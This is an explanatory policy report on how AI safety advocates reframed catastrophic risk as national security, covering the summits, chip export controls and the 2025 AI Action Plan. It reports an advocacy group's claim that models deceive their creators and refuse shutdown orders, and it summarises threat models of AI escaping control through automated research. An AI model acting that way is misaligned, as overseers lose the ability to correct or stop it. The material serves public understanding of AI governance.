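# How AI safety advocates adapted to governments that put AI opportunity first

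## What changed in government, and what choices did safety advocates face?

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that want public policy to prevent catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence. They include think tanks, campaign groups, researchers and, on some issues, AI companies. In 2023 and 2024 several governments took up their concern. Britain and South Korea hosted summits on it, and Britain and the United States set up public institutes to test the most capable models. Early in 2025 the new Trump administration and, to differing degrees, other governments began to put growth, adoption and national leadership in AI ahead of precaution against its risks. These opportunity-first governments stopped building their AI policy around the risks, though they did not always deny them. Advocates had to decide what they could still ask for, whom to ask, and on what grounds.

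### The risks at issue

Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass death or comparable harm. One source of this risk is misuse, in which an AI system makes it easier for people to do deliberate damage. For instance, it can help a small group design a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid.

AI systems can also cause harm that nobody intended. Developers train a model on data and feedback instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so it may act on goals that differ from the ones they had in mind, a problem called misalignment. This is usually a nuisance in a simple chatbot, but a system that can write software, spend money and work for days without supervision could do a good deal of damage before anybody noticed. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them.

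In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, 28 countries and the European Union warned that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or through problems of control, which arise when a system does not follow human intent. Misuse was always easier to explain to officials, because governments had long employed people who worked on terrorism and hacking, while almost nobody in public service had worked on the loss of human control over AI.

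### Direct access in 2023 and 2024

In those two years, safety advocates briefed leaders directly. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) has the best account of how this worked in Britain. In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, visited Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. After some polite talk about economic opportunity, Sunak surprised them by asking about the risks, and in particular why they had signed a declaration that put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit that autumn and got each of them to agree to let a new government task force test their models before release.

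China and the United States both attended the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Sunak turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute, with £100 million of public money, and its staff began to test whether new models could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks or escape their creators' control. By January 2025 they had tested 16 models. The US vice president, Kamala Harris, announced an American institute at the same time, with about a tenth of the budget. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, agreed to lead a scientific report on the risks, as IET reported. An interim version was ready for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. A wider group of companies also presented safety frameworks there, which were their own plans for handling dangerous capabilities.

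Nearly all of this depended on goodwill. Quartz noted at the time that binding regulation was not among the goals at Bletchley. When British officials asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, the companies refused. According to TIME, the officials privately conceded that they should never have asked. They judged it more important to keep the companies friendly than to press them. The United States had gone somewhat further. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required, among other things, that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government, but a later president could revoke it.

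### The turn of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was the 59th of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and Trump gave no separate reason for revoking it. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that conflicted with the new policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it. He also gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

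The international shift came at the Paris AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits. France, as host, had changed the name and widened the agenda to include innovation and investment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended, describes the result in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for RUSI, the British defence think tank. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment. Participants who wanted to present work on security threats or company safety frameworks hired hotel rooms around the city. Bengio's report, by now complete, was presented in a back room. Axios reported that the staff of the American AI Safety Institute had not been invited.

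People remember the summit for Vice President JD Vance's speech. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), records his four commitments: to keep American AI the world's standard, to avoid excessive regulation, to keep AI free of ideological bias, and to pursue growth that favours workers. He told the delegates that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

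Advocates could learn more about their position from less famous passages of the speech. Vance warned that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would serve the public or the company. In 2023 the support of AI executives had helped advocates gain access to 10 Downing Street, but now the same support could count against a proposal. Vance also left advocates some openings by promising to protect American AI and chips from theft and to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. Near the end he acknowledged that not every safety concern would "go out the window", though "focus matters".

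The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 nations signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Their reasons seem to have differed. Observers widely attributed the American refusal to the statement's language about diversity and inclusion. British officials complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security, objections that are consistent with taking risk seriously. Ó hÉigeartaigh admits in his RUSI commentary that he and many colleagues expected the new hosts to respect what Bletchley had begun, and underestimated how fast priorities were shifting. Rob Reich of Stanford called the summit a major shift away from risk and towards opportunity and national self-interest in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025).

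Three days after Paris, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* put chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse at the centre of the institute's work and ruled out bias and freedom of speech. It did not mention loss of control. But Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and the RUSI commentary quotes him elsewhere calling the loss of control over advanced AI "catastrophic". The new name is therefore weak evidence about what the institute's researchers went on to do. According to its official page, the institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, and its stated mission is again to study the risks of advanced AI in general.

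The American institute had a harder time. In February 2025 it faced the mass firing of recently hired federal staff, who made up most of its workforce. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess rival states' AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The limit to "demonstrable" risks narrows the job considerably, since much of the worry about loss of control concerns systems more capable than any that CAISI could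 then test. The name may change again, as a June 2026 bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) provides for a "Center for AI Security and Innovation".

### Who the advocates are

Think tanks such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in the United States write proposals and brief officials. They need access to officials, which tends to make them careful about what they say in public.

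Campaign and lobbying groups vary more. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, combines policy work with public campaigns. PauseAI and ControlAI appeal to the public and legislators for much stricter limits.

Researchers such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, give safety advocacy scientific credibility. They can say unwelcome things more freely than a think tank can. AI companies are only sometimes advocates for safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all asked governments to pay attention to catastrophic risk, but they also sell AI.

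Americans for Responsible Innovation gave an early example of how to talk to the new administration. When the firings threatened the American institute, the group's president, Brad Carson, appealed to the administration's own goal, telling Axios that losing so many technical staff would "gravely undermine our ability to ensure America leads in AI". In June the group's Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed CAISI as the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The group chose a reading that let it keep talking with the administration, though it could equally have described the announcement as removing safety from the government's vocabulary.

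### Four courses of action

Jess Whittlestone, senior advisor for AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, describes three options for safety advocates in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*.

The first option is to raise political interest. Advocates can take better arguments to decision-makers, or go to the public and hope that its concern will put pressure on politicians. Either way, they assume that important people would care more if they knew more. Whittlestone thinks this is reasonable up to a point.

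On Whittlestone's second path, advocates accept the government's current level of interest and look for measures that reduce AI risk and also serve a goal the government already has. A ministry focused on growth might fund AI-assisted vaccine development, which would also help against an engineered pathogen. Officials who want to know where the technology is heading, or what a rival state could do with it, have their own reasons to fund an institute that tests models. Any government would want to be ready for a large cyberattack, and the same preparation makes it easier to spot early signs of something worse. Whittlestone insists that the benefit be genuine and warns against disguising safety policy as something else. This path includes reframing, in which advocates argue for a safety measure on grounds the government already accepts. Reframing is honest as long as the measure would do what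 they promise.

A third option is to prepare. Political interest in AI safety rises and falls, and a startling new capability or a conspicuous failure could revive it quickly. Advocates can draft regulation that no legislature would pass today, so that it is ready if interest returns.

Whittlestone would like the field to follow all three at once, with organisations dividing the work because few could manage it alone. This division is difficult because a group that tells voters their government is reckless may lose access to officials, while a think tank that speaks only of competitiveness does little to spread concern about loss of control.

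Advocates could also take a fourth course, open opposition, which Whittlestone does not list. Opponents challenge the government's priorities and demand binding limits, a slowdown or a halt, turning to elections, lawsuits or protest if persuasion fails. Like advocates on her first path, they appeal to the public, but they no longer try to be useful to the government in power. The opposite course is accommodation, which means working within the government's stated priorities to win partial measures. Commentators such as Anton Leicht, who writes on the politics of AI, have since argued over which mix of approaches served the cause best.

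### How to judge the results

Success is easy to mistake in this field, because a meeting, a quotation in a government plan and a law can all look like influence. Four tests help to tell them apart:

- Did the advocates keep access to the people who decide?
- Did the government adopt their text, or at least the substance of it?
- Does the result bind anyone, with a duty that somebody can enforce?
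- Does it still address loss of control, or only misuse and ordinary crime?

The Bletchley Declaration does well on three of these tests, although it was not binding. Company heads and other advocates had the attention of ministers, the governments named the risks that worried them, and the text included problems of control. CAISI's remit of June 2025 kept the testing that advocates wanted, but left the agreements voluntary and did not mention loss of control. The last two tests detect dilution, which happens when a proposal loses its duties, its penalties or its focus on the original risk before it is adopted.

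None of the tests shows that advocates caused a government's decision. A government may do what advocates asked for its own reasons, or because someone else asked first. For example, someone who advised the Commerce Department in May 2025 to drop the word "safety" from its institute's name would have seen the department do so within weeks. But Representative Jay Obernolte had already said in February that he would reintroduce a bill to rename it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

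Credit for the Bletchley summit is hard to assign, even though it is the advocates' best case for their influence. In the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of the consultations beforehand, ministers thanked academics, businesses and civil society for views that had "helped shape the conversation". ACOBA, the British watchdog on former ministers' jobs, called Sunak the summit's "driving force" in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, written when he was about to advise one of the companies he had invited. Both accounts can be true, and neither shows whether the summit would have happened without the advocates. Better evidence would be a sentence that passes from a proposal into a law, a draft that changes after a meeting, or an official's account of whose argument prevailed. Such evidence is scarce, and the groups that claim credit usually need to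 convince donors of their influence.

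## How was catastrophic risk recast as national security and competition with China?

Some safety advocates turned to national security before Trump took office. In the weeks after the November 2024 election, they advised one another to look for projects that would reduce catastrophic risk and also serve American security or economic interests. Measures against chip smuggling, better cybersecurity at AI companies, and work on the threat from chemical and biological weapons all seemed promising. International safety treaties seemed a poor fit because they would mainly restrain American companies and give the United States little in return.

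By February 2025 established groups were making the same case in public. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*, published the week after the Paris summit, quotes two of them. Varun Krovi, executive director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying affiliate of a research non-profit, called for chip export controls and federal support for American chip production. Krovi said these steps would make AI safer and "align with the administration's commitment to innovation". Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute spoke of a "strategic advantage over China" along with preventing catastrophic risks. Krovi's request did not fully match the administration's plans, because Tech Brew also reported that the government was about to fire staff at the office that supported domestic chip production.

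### Four concerns in the language of security

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out the fullest version of the security argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argued that governments should treat advanced AI as they treat nuclear, chemical and biological technologies. Each of the advocates' main concerns changed somewhat when put in those terms.

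Dangerous capabilities were the easiest concern to recast as national security. Advocates already wanted developers to test before release whether models could help people misuse them, and the security version of the argument focused on terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and argue that AI could supply the expertise such a group lacks. They doubt that defenders could keep up by using the same AI, because a pathogen spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure, and the operators of power grids and water plants may leave software unpatched for years. Their argument leads to the familiar policies of testing models, checking who the customers are, and building in safeguards against misuse.

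Advocates first worried about stolen model weights because anyone with a copy can strip out the developer's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. A security official would see the same theft as espionage, with a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang stealing an American strategic asset. Advocates asked for much stronger security inside AI companies, including protection against insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues thought existing security was poor, and wrote that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies.

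The concern about an unsafe race changed the most. Advocates had argued that developers competing to be first would cut corners on safety, and many concluded that everyone should slow down together, as the Future of Life Institute's open letter had asked in 2023. In the security version, the danger is that China will develop advanced AI first, and the remedy is to deny it the chips it needs. This view is compatible with caring about safety, because a developer with a year's lead can delay a release for more tests and stay ahead, which a developer with a week's lead probably cannot do. But a lead improves safety only if the developer uses it to be more careful, and export controls do not require that.

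Loss of control was hard to recast as a national security threat because it doesn't come from a particular country. Hendrycks and colleagues listed it as a third threat, beside rival states and terrorists, and reasoned that a country that loses control of its AI endangers every other country. They described several ways this could happen. Companies and armies might come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off became impractical, or one person might deliberately release a capable system without safeguards. AI might also take over AI research itself. They imagined 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if these sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and human supervisors would struggle to follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues thought running such a process at full speed would probably lead to loss of control.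 They called for close monitoring of automated AI research at home and proposed a theory of deterrence for such research in rival states.

### How mutual sabotage is meant to restrain a race

During the Cold War, neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other would have retaliated devastatingly. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues call their AI counterpart mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They intend it to deter any state from trying to dominate the others by building superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

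If the United States began a crash programme to do so and kept control of the system, it could use it to dominate China. If it lost control, the system would threaten everybody, including China. China would therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, and the paper argues that it would also have the means. It could begin with espionage, then use insiders to corrupt the training data or the weights, then launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre.

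The Americans could not easily protect themselves. Burying a data centre takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raises the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and insiders could still reach it. American planners who understood this would not start the programme, and Chinese planners would hold back for the same reason.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argued that this situation already existed in 2025 and that states only had to recognise it. To keep it stable, the paper proposed that each side should know which act would provoke which response, that large data centres should stand far from cities, and that inspections should help rivals tell a threatening project from a data centre that merely runs a consumer chatbot. It rejected a voluntary halt, arguing that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and that nobody could verify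 compliance. It also rejected a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had suggested, predicting that it would provoke an attack.

"Superintelligence Strategy" is open to the obvious complaint that it encourages countries to attack each other's data centres. It presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a description of where the great powers already stand, and says that physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. But it also recommends that states expand their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects.

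*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that opposes a national race to build AI with general human-level ability, is more sympathetic. It treats deterrence as promising because mutual threats slow both sides down. But it warns that deterrence risks military escalation and that sabotage would probably only delay progress. The standoff would also become dangerously unstable if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, because only the threat of missile strikes would be left.

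Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They did not mean the standoff to last for decades, and they wanted states to use it to agree on inspections, so that nobody would have to rely on spying alone. This depends on inspections starting before good defences against spying are in place. But they also want AI companies to guard their weights against thieves, and defences that keep out a criminal gang also make spying harder for a foreign agency.

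The nuclear analogy is weakest on warning. Radar can detect a missile launch, but no instrument can detect that a training run is about to produce superintelligence, and rivals could easily disagree about whether a project had become threatening. The paper acknowledges this difficulty and calls defining escalation thresholds a "wicked" problem, one with no clean technical solution.

### Chip export controls from 2025 to late 2026

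Legislators could do more with the paper's proposals on chips. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Few companies can make the chips, and the amount of computing power behind a model is a good guide to its ability, so a government that knows where the chips are can tell a good deal about who could build a dangerous system. They proposed licences for sales, notice of every resale, and more inspectors. They also proposed chips that work out which country they are in by timing signals from several known points, and that shut down if they cross a forbidden border. They meant these controls mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small rogue states, and hoped that the great powers would cooperate as they had over nuclear material, but policymakers in Washington directed chip controls at China.

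The Biden administration began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, just before it left office. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and new controls on certain model weights. It therefore covered two of the advocates' requests. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

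The administration began charging for chip sales to China that it had earlier blocked on security grounds. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that it stopped exports in April 2025, including those of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within American limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied hard, and in July the administration let sales resume. It then announced a 15 per cent fee on them. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A January 2026 rule let officials consider licences for such sales case by case.

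Many members of Congress wanted tighter controls on chip exports instead. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, proposed by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, which would have given American companies access to advanced chips before anyone could export them to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove it from that year's defence bill. Banks's office has since said that the January 2026 rule incorporated the act's core principles, in a release carried by WBIW as *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). This was a mixed victory at best, because the same rule opened the way for H200 sales.

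In July 2026 senators moved to put three more bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By December, negotiators had settled on roughly these terms:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, a generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
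- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips that leave the country.
- The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. It mainly affects the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

The tracking proposal had broad support, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March by 42 votes to none. In September, a group led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, urged congressional leaders to leave it out, arguing that even the impression of government control would make foreign customers distrust American technology. Anthropic was the notable exception to the industry's lobbying. The Chinese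 embassy also objected, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage", according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

A smuggling scandal then increased pressure on the administration. In November 2026, Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia reinstated him within weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues had described a very similar hypothetical case in March 2025, in which a facility in Singapore acquires chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China.

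Days after the resignation, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in other countries. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will supply Chinese companies with computing power above a set threshold. Data centres that already supply that much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Singapore and Malaysia, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

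By then Nvidia had stopped shipping its Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales in China at $2.4 billion in the third quarter. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first backed the three bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes this as the last approval the bills needed to enter the defence package. As of 7 December, the Senate had not passed them.

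### What the advocates won and lost

Krovi's February 2025 request was fairly successful. Export rules are legally binding, unlike CAISI's agreements with developers, and the November rule extends to rented computing power, which controls on physical shipments had not covered. If the defence bill passes with the three measures in it, the next president will not be able to undo them without Congress.

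Advocates also suffered considerable losses. China bought billions of dollars' worth of chips that a stricter policy would have denied it. The November rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for model weights, which was the only export control that dealt directly with the theft or transfer of models.

Advocates may not have caused much of this result. Officials had restricted chips since 2022 for military reasons, and the latest rule followed a scandal that the safety movement did not cause. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The announcement refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips", but "super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, and the only danger the announcement describes is foreign access to American technology.

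Banks's bill has the same limits. None of the provisions his office lists concerns testing models or keeping them under human control. One orders the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" for winning the race with China.

### Does talk of a race lower safety standards?

Critics of the security argument had expected this. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse both AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of using a supposed arms race to weaken the standards that military technology should meet.

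Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now invoke a race with China to avoid safety thresholds and to hurry AI into weapons and critical infrastructure. Their case begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed methods for deciding how much risk from nuclear power a society should accept. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought engineers should measure a risk and democratic institutions should decide whether to accept it. The United States thus set safety thresholds during a real nuclear arms race.

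Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how AI developers use safety terms. In older engineering fields, a safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They think developers have loosened this and similar terms so much that systems can appear safe even though they would fail the traditional tests. Adversaries could exploit the flaws in those systems, so rushing to adopt them might make the United States less secure.

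The history shows that rivalry doesn't have to lower standards. It is harder to show that safety advocates have lowered any standards. Vance and many senators would have talked about a race with China without their help, and people use the idea to argue for opposite policies. Industry groups said the chip bills would hand AI supremacy to competitors, while Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said Trump was giving China what it needed to win.

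*Superintelligence Strategy*, however, gives the critics some support. Hendrycks and colleagues call AI-enabled weapons "increasingly essential" and recommend bringing AI carefully into military command. They also warn that competition could corrupt judgement, and that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. They want governments to stay near the limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. But the same document urges states to compete, and an official can easily follow that advice while ignoring the advice about risk.

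Advocates can reply that security officials were the only audience left. This was partly true in early 2025, just after Vance's speech in Paris, but only in Washington, since advocates could still appeal to state legislators and voters. A unanimous committee vote on chip tracking also suggests that advocates judged Congress correctly. But even if this explains why they chose the security argument, the argument may still have done harm.

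Voters do seem to favour the policy. Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) cites a national defence survey that the Ronald Reagan Institute published on 3 December 2026. In it, 64 per cent wanted chip trade policy to give priority to preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI, while 24 per cent preferred to let American companies sell their technology abroad. Asked specifically about strict limits on selling the most advanced chips to China, 57 per cent were in favour and 36 per cent were opposed. Banks, speaking at the institute's forum, put support at over 60 per cent. The poll cannot show whether the security argument produced that support or whether a safety argument would have done better. To find out, researchers would have to present the two arguments to separate, randomly chosen groups and compare the answers.

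## What did safety organisations ask of the 2025 AI Action Plan, and what survived?

On 6 February 2025, days before Vance spoke in Paris, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, which Trump had given his advisers 180 days to write. Some safety advocates doubted that anyone would listen. But responding took little effort, and they thought a response might do some good if it presented safety as a way to keep America ahead.

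The terms of the request encouraged that approach. NITRD, the federal computing research programme that helped to run the request, said the plan would set out how to sustain American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. Comments closed on 15 March, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. The plan consists mostly of recommended actions for federal agencies. IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, points out that the plan has no force of law and no direct authority over what the government does.

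### Who responded

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, used AI to sort the responses. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counts 10,068 submissions, 9,313 of them from individuals. About 95 per cent of the individuals wrote about AI and copyright, mostly in very short comments. IFP looked for policy ideas mainly in the submissions of 721 organisations, which made 4,784 recommendations. Of these, 1,129 concerned infrastructure, 721 security, 605 evidence of AI's risks and 194 export controls, and a recommendation could count under more than one topic. IAPP found 755 organisations among the same responses, so the totals depend somewhat on who sorted them.

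The 605 recommendations on evidence of risks included standard tests for dangerous models, systems for reporting incidents and money for research into how models work. IFP noticed that the leading AI developers tended to avoid this topic. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), from the Harvard Kennedy School, also found little advocacy for safety in the technology industry apart from Anthropic's. The three researchers read 45 submissions closely and had a language model assign every usable submission to one or two of six worldviews, such as "accelerationist", "safety advocate" and "national security hawk".

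Their method may have missed some safety advocates. They instructed the model to label a comment as hawkish if it stressed export controls or American leadership in a global race. The model could therefore have labelled as hawkish an organisation that had recast its safety proposals in terms of national security, although the second label would have caught some of these cases.

### What the organisations asked for

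The most accommodating submission came from IFP, which is not primarily a safety group but whose proposals overlapped heavily with what safety groups wanted. IFP (2025) proposed "Special Compute Zones", where AI companies would get fast permits for enormous data centres in return for protecting their models against the best foreign hackers. IFP reasoned that no company would do this alone, because a developer that spent enough on security to stop Chinese state hackers might fall behind competitors that did not.

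IFP also wanted a research programme as ambitious as the Human Genome Project on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. It argued that unreliable and opaque systems were holding back military use of AI. It asked the administration to give the AI Safety Institute a national security mission, with reports going directly to the officials who needed them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) arranged 26 recommendations under three goals from Trump's January order: national security, human flourishing and economic competitiveness. Several, such as those on faster drug discovery and better batteries, had little to do with catastrophic risk. Others were familiar safety proposals. The group wanted developers with federal contracts to show that their models had safeguards against helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. It wanted suppliers of synthetic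 DNA to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences, with closer checks on riskier orders. It also asked for a confidential channel for developers to voluntarily report dangerous AI behaviour, and for protection for employees who reported it. The introduction mentioned keeping AI under human control, but most of the security argument concerned terrorists, hackers and spies.

Two other specialist groups stayed close to their areas of expertise. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) organised its advice around building trust in American AI, denying advantages to adversaries and preparing to adapt as the technology changed. METR is a non-profit that tests models for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. Its *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025) began with its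 technical record, which included evaluating GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in partnership with their developers.

Anthropic asked for much of what a safety group might have, according to Carvão and colleagues. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, test powerful models for national security risks and help developers guard against theft. It warned that the loss of a single frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". It also accepted that the government should legally require developers to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence that AI systems posed them.

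The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) gave the bluntest account of the danger. The group told the White House that advanced models already deceived their creators and refused orders to shut down, and that a total loss of control could kill millions of people. Its first priority was third-party national security audits of advanced AI. It also asked for more explainability research, more agents to enforce chip controls, and a requirement that leading developers take part in emergency planning.

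The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) made the most demanding requests, but in language written for Trump. Jason Van Beek, who wrote it, had spent 20 years as an adviser to John Thune, by then the Senate majority leader. The first heading was "Protect the presidency from power loss to an out-of-control AI". Under it, Van Beek asked for a moratorium on AI systems that might escape human control, including those able to improve or copy themselves. He also asked for a mandatory off-switch in every advanced system, which would halt the system automatically if it behaved dangerously and let only a human restart it.

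Van Beek proposed similar controls for the chips that run the most dangerous models. Each large cluster would need a licence that an authorised server kept renewing by signal. The chips would stop working if the signal failed or if they left an approved area. Companies would have to report critical security incidents within 72 hours. He also proposed banning AI with superhuman persuasion and creating a council of religious representatives to advise on ethical guidelines.

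### What the White House adopted

The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In most of it, the White House proposed to help the industry grow by removing regulations that slowed AI down, opening federal land to data centres, encouraging developers to release their model weights, selling American AI abroad, and limiting some federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules. But in the introduction, it also promised to prevent misuse and theft of advanced technology and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The detailed recommendations, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), include several of the advocates' requests.

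| Request | Grounds given | Closest passage in the plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests of frontier models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, IFP, Anthropic) | Early warning of cyber and biological dangers, and knowledge of rivals' models | CAISI should evaluate frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers" | Adopted, with no duty on developers |
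| Interpretability research (IFP, Center for AI Policy) | Reliable AI is safer, more competitive and fit for military use | A Pentagon-led programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack | Adopted, with no stated budget |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Terrorists could order the parts of a pathogen | Institutions with federal research funding must use suppliers that screen orders and customers | Adopted, with enforcement |
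| Incident reports, either voluntary (Americans for Responsible Innovation) or compulsory within 72 hours (Future of Life Institute) | Evidence for policymakers, and national security | A centre for sharing information on AI security threats, and AI in existing incident response plans | Weakened |
| Protection of model weights (Americans for Responsible Innovation, IFP, Anthropic) | Foreign governments could steal strategic technology | Agencies should work with developers against hackers and insider threats | Weakened, with no conditions for companies |
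| Location checks on chips (IFP, Future of Life Institute) | Smugglers supply China | Agencies should "explore" location verification | Weakened |
| Compulsory tests or outside audits (Center for AI Policy, and Anthropic on one condition) | Loss of control, and national security | None | Absent |
| A moratorium, off-switches and licences for chip clusters (Future of Life Institute) | Human control and presidential authority | None | Absent |
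| Protection for whistleblowers (Americans for Responsible Innovation, Future of Life Institute) | AI companies work in secrecy | None | Absent |
| Penalties for AI with superhuman powers of persuasion (Future of Life Institute) | Consumer protection, and AI free of social agendas | A review of federal consumer cases that "unduly burden AI innovation" | Contrary to the request |

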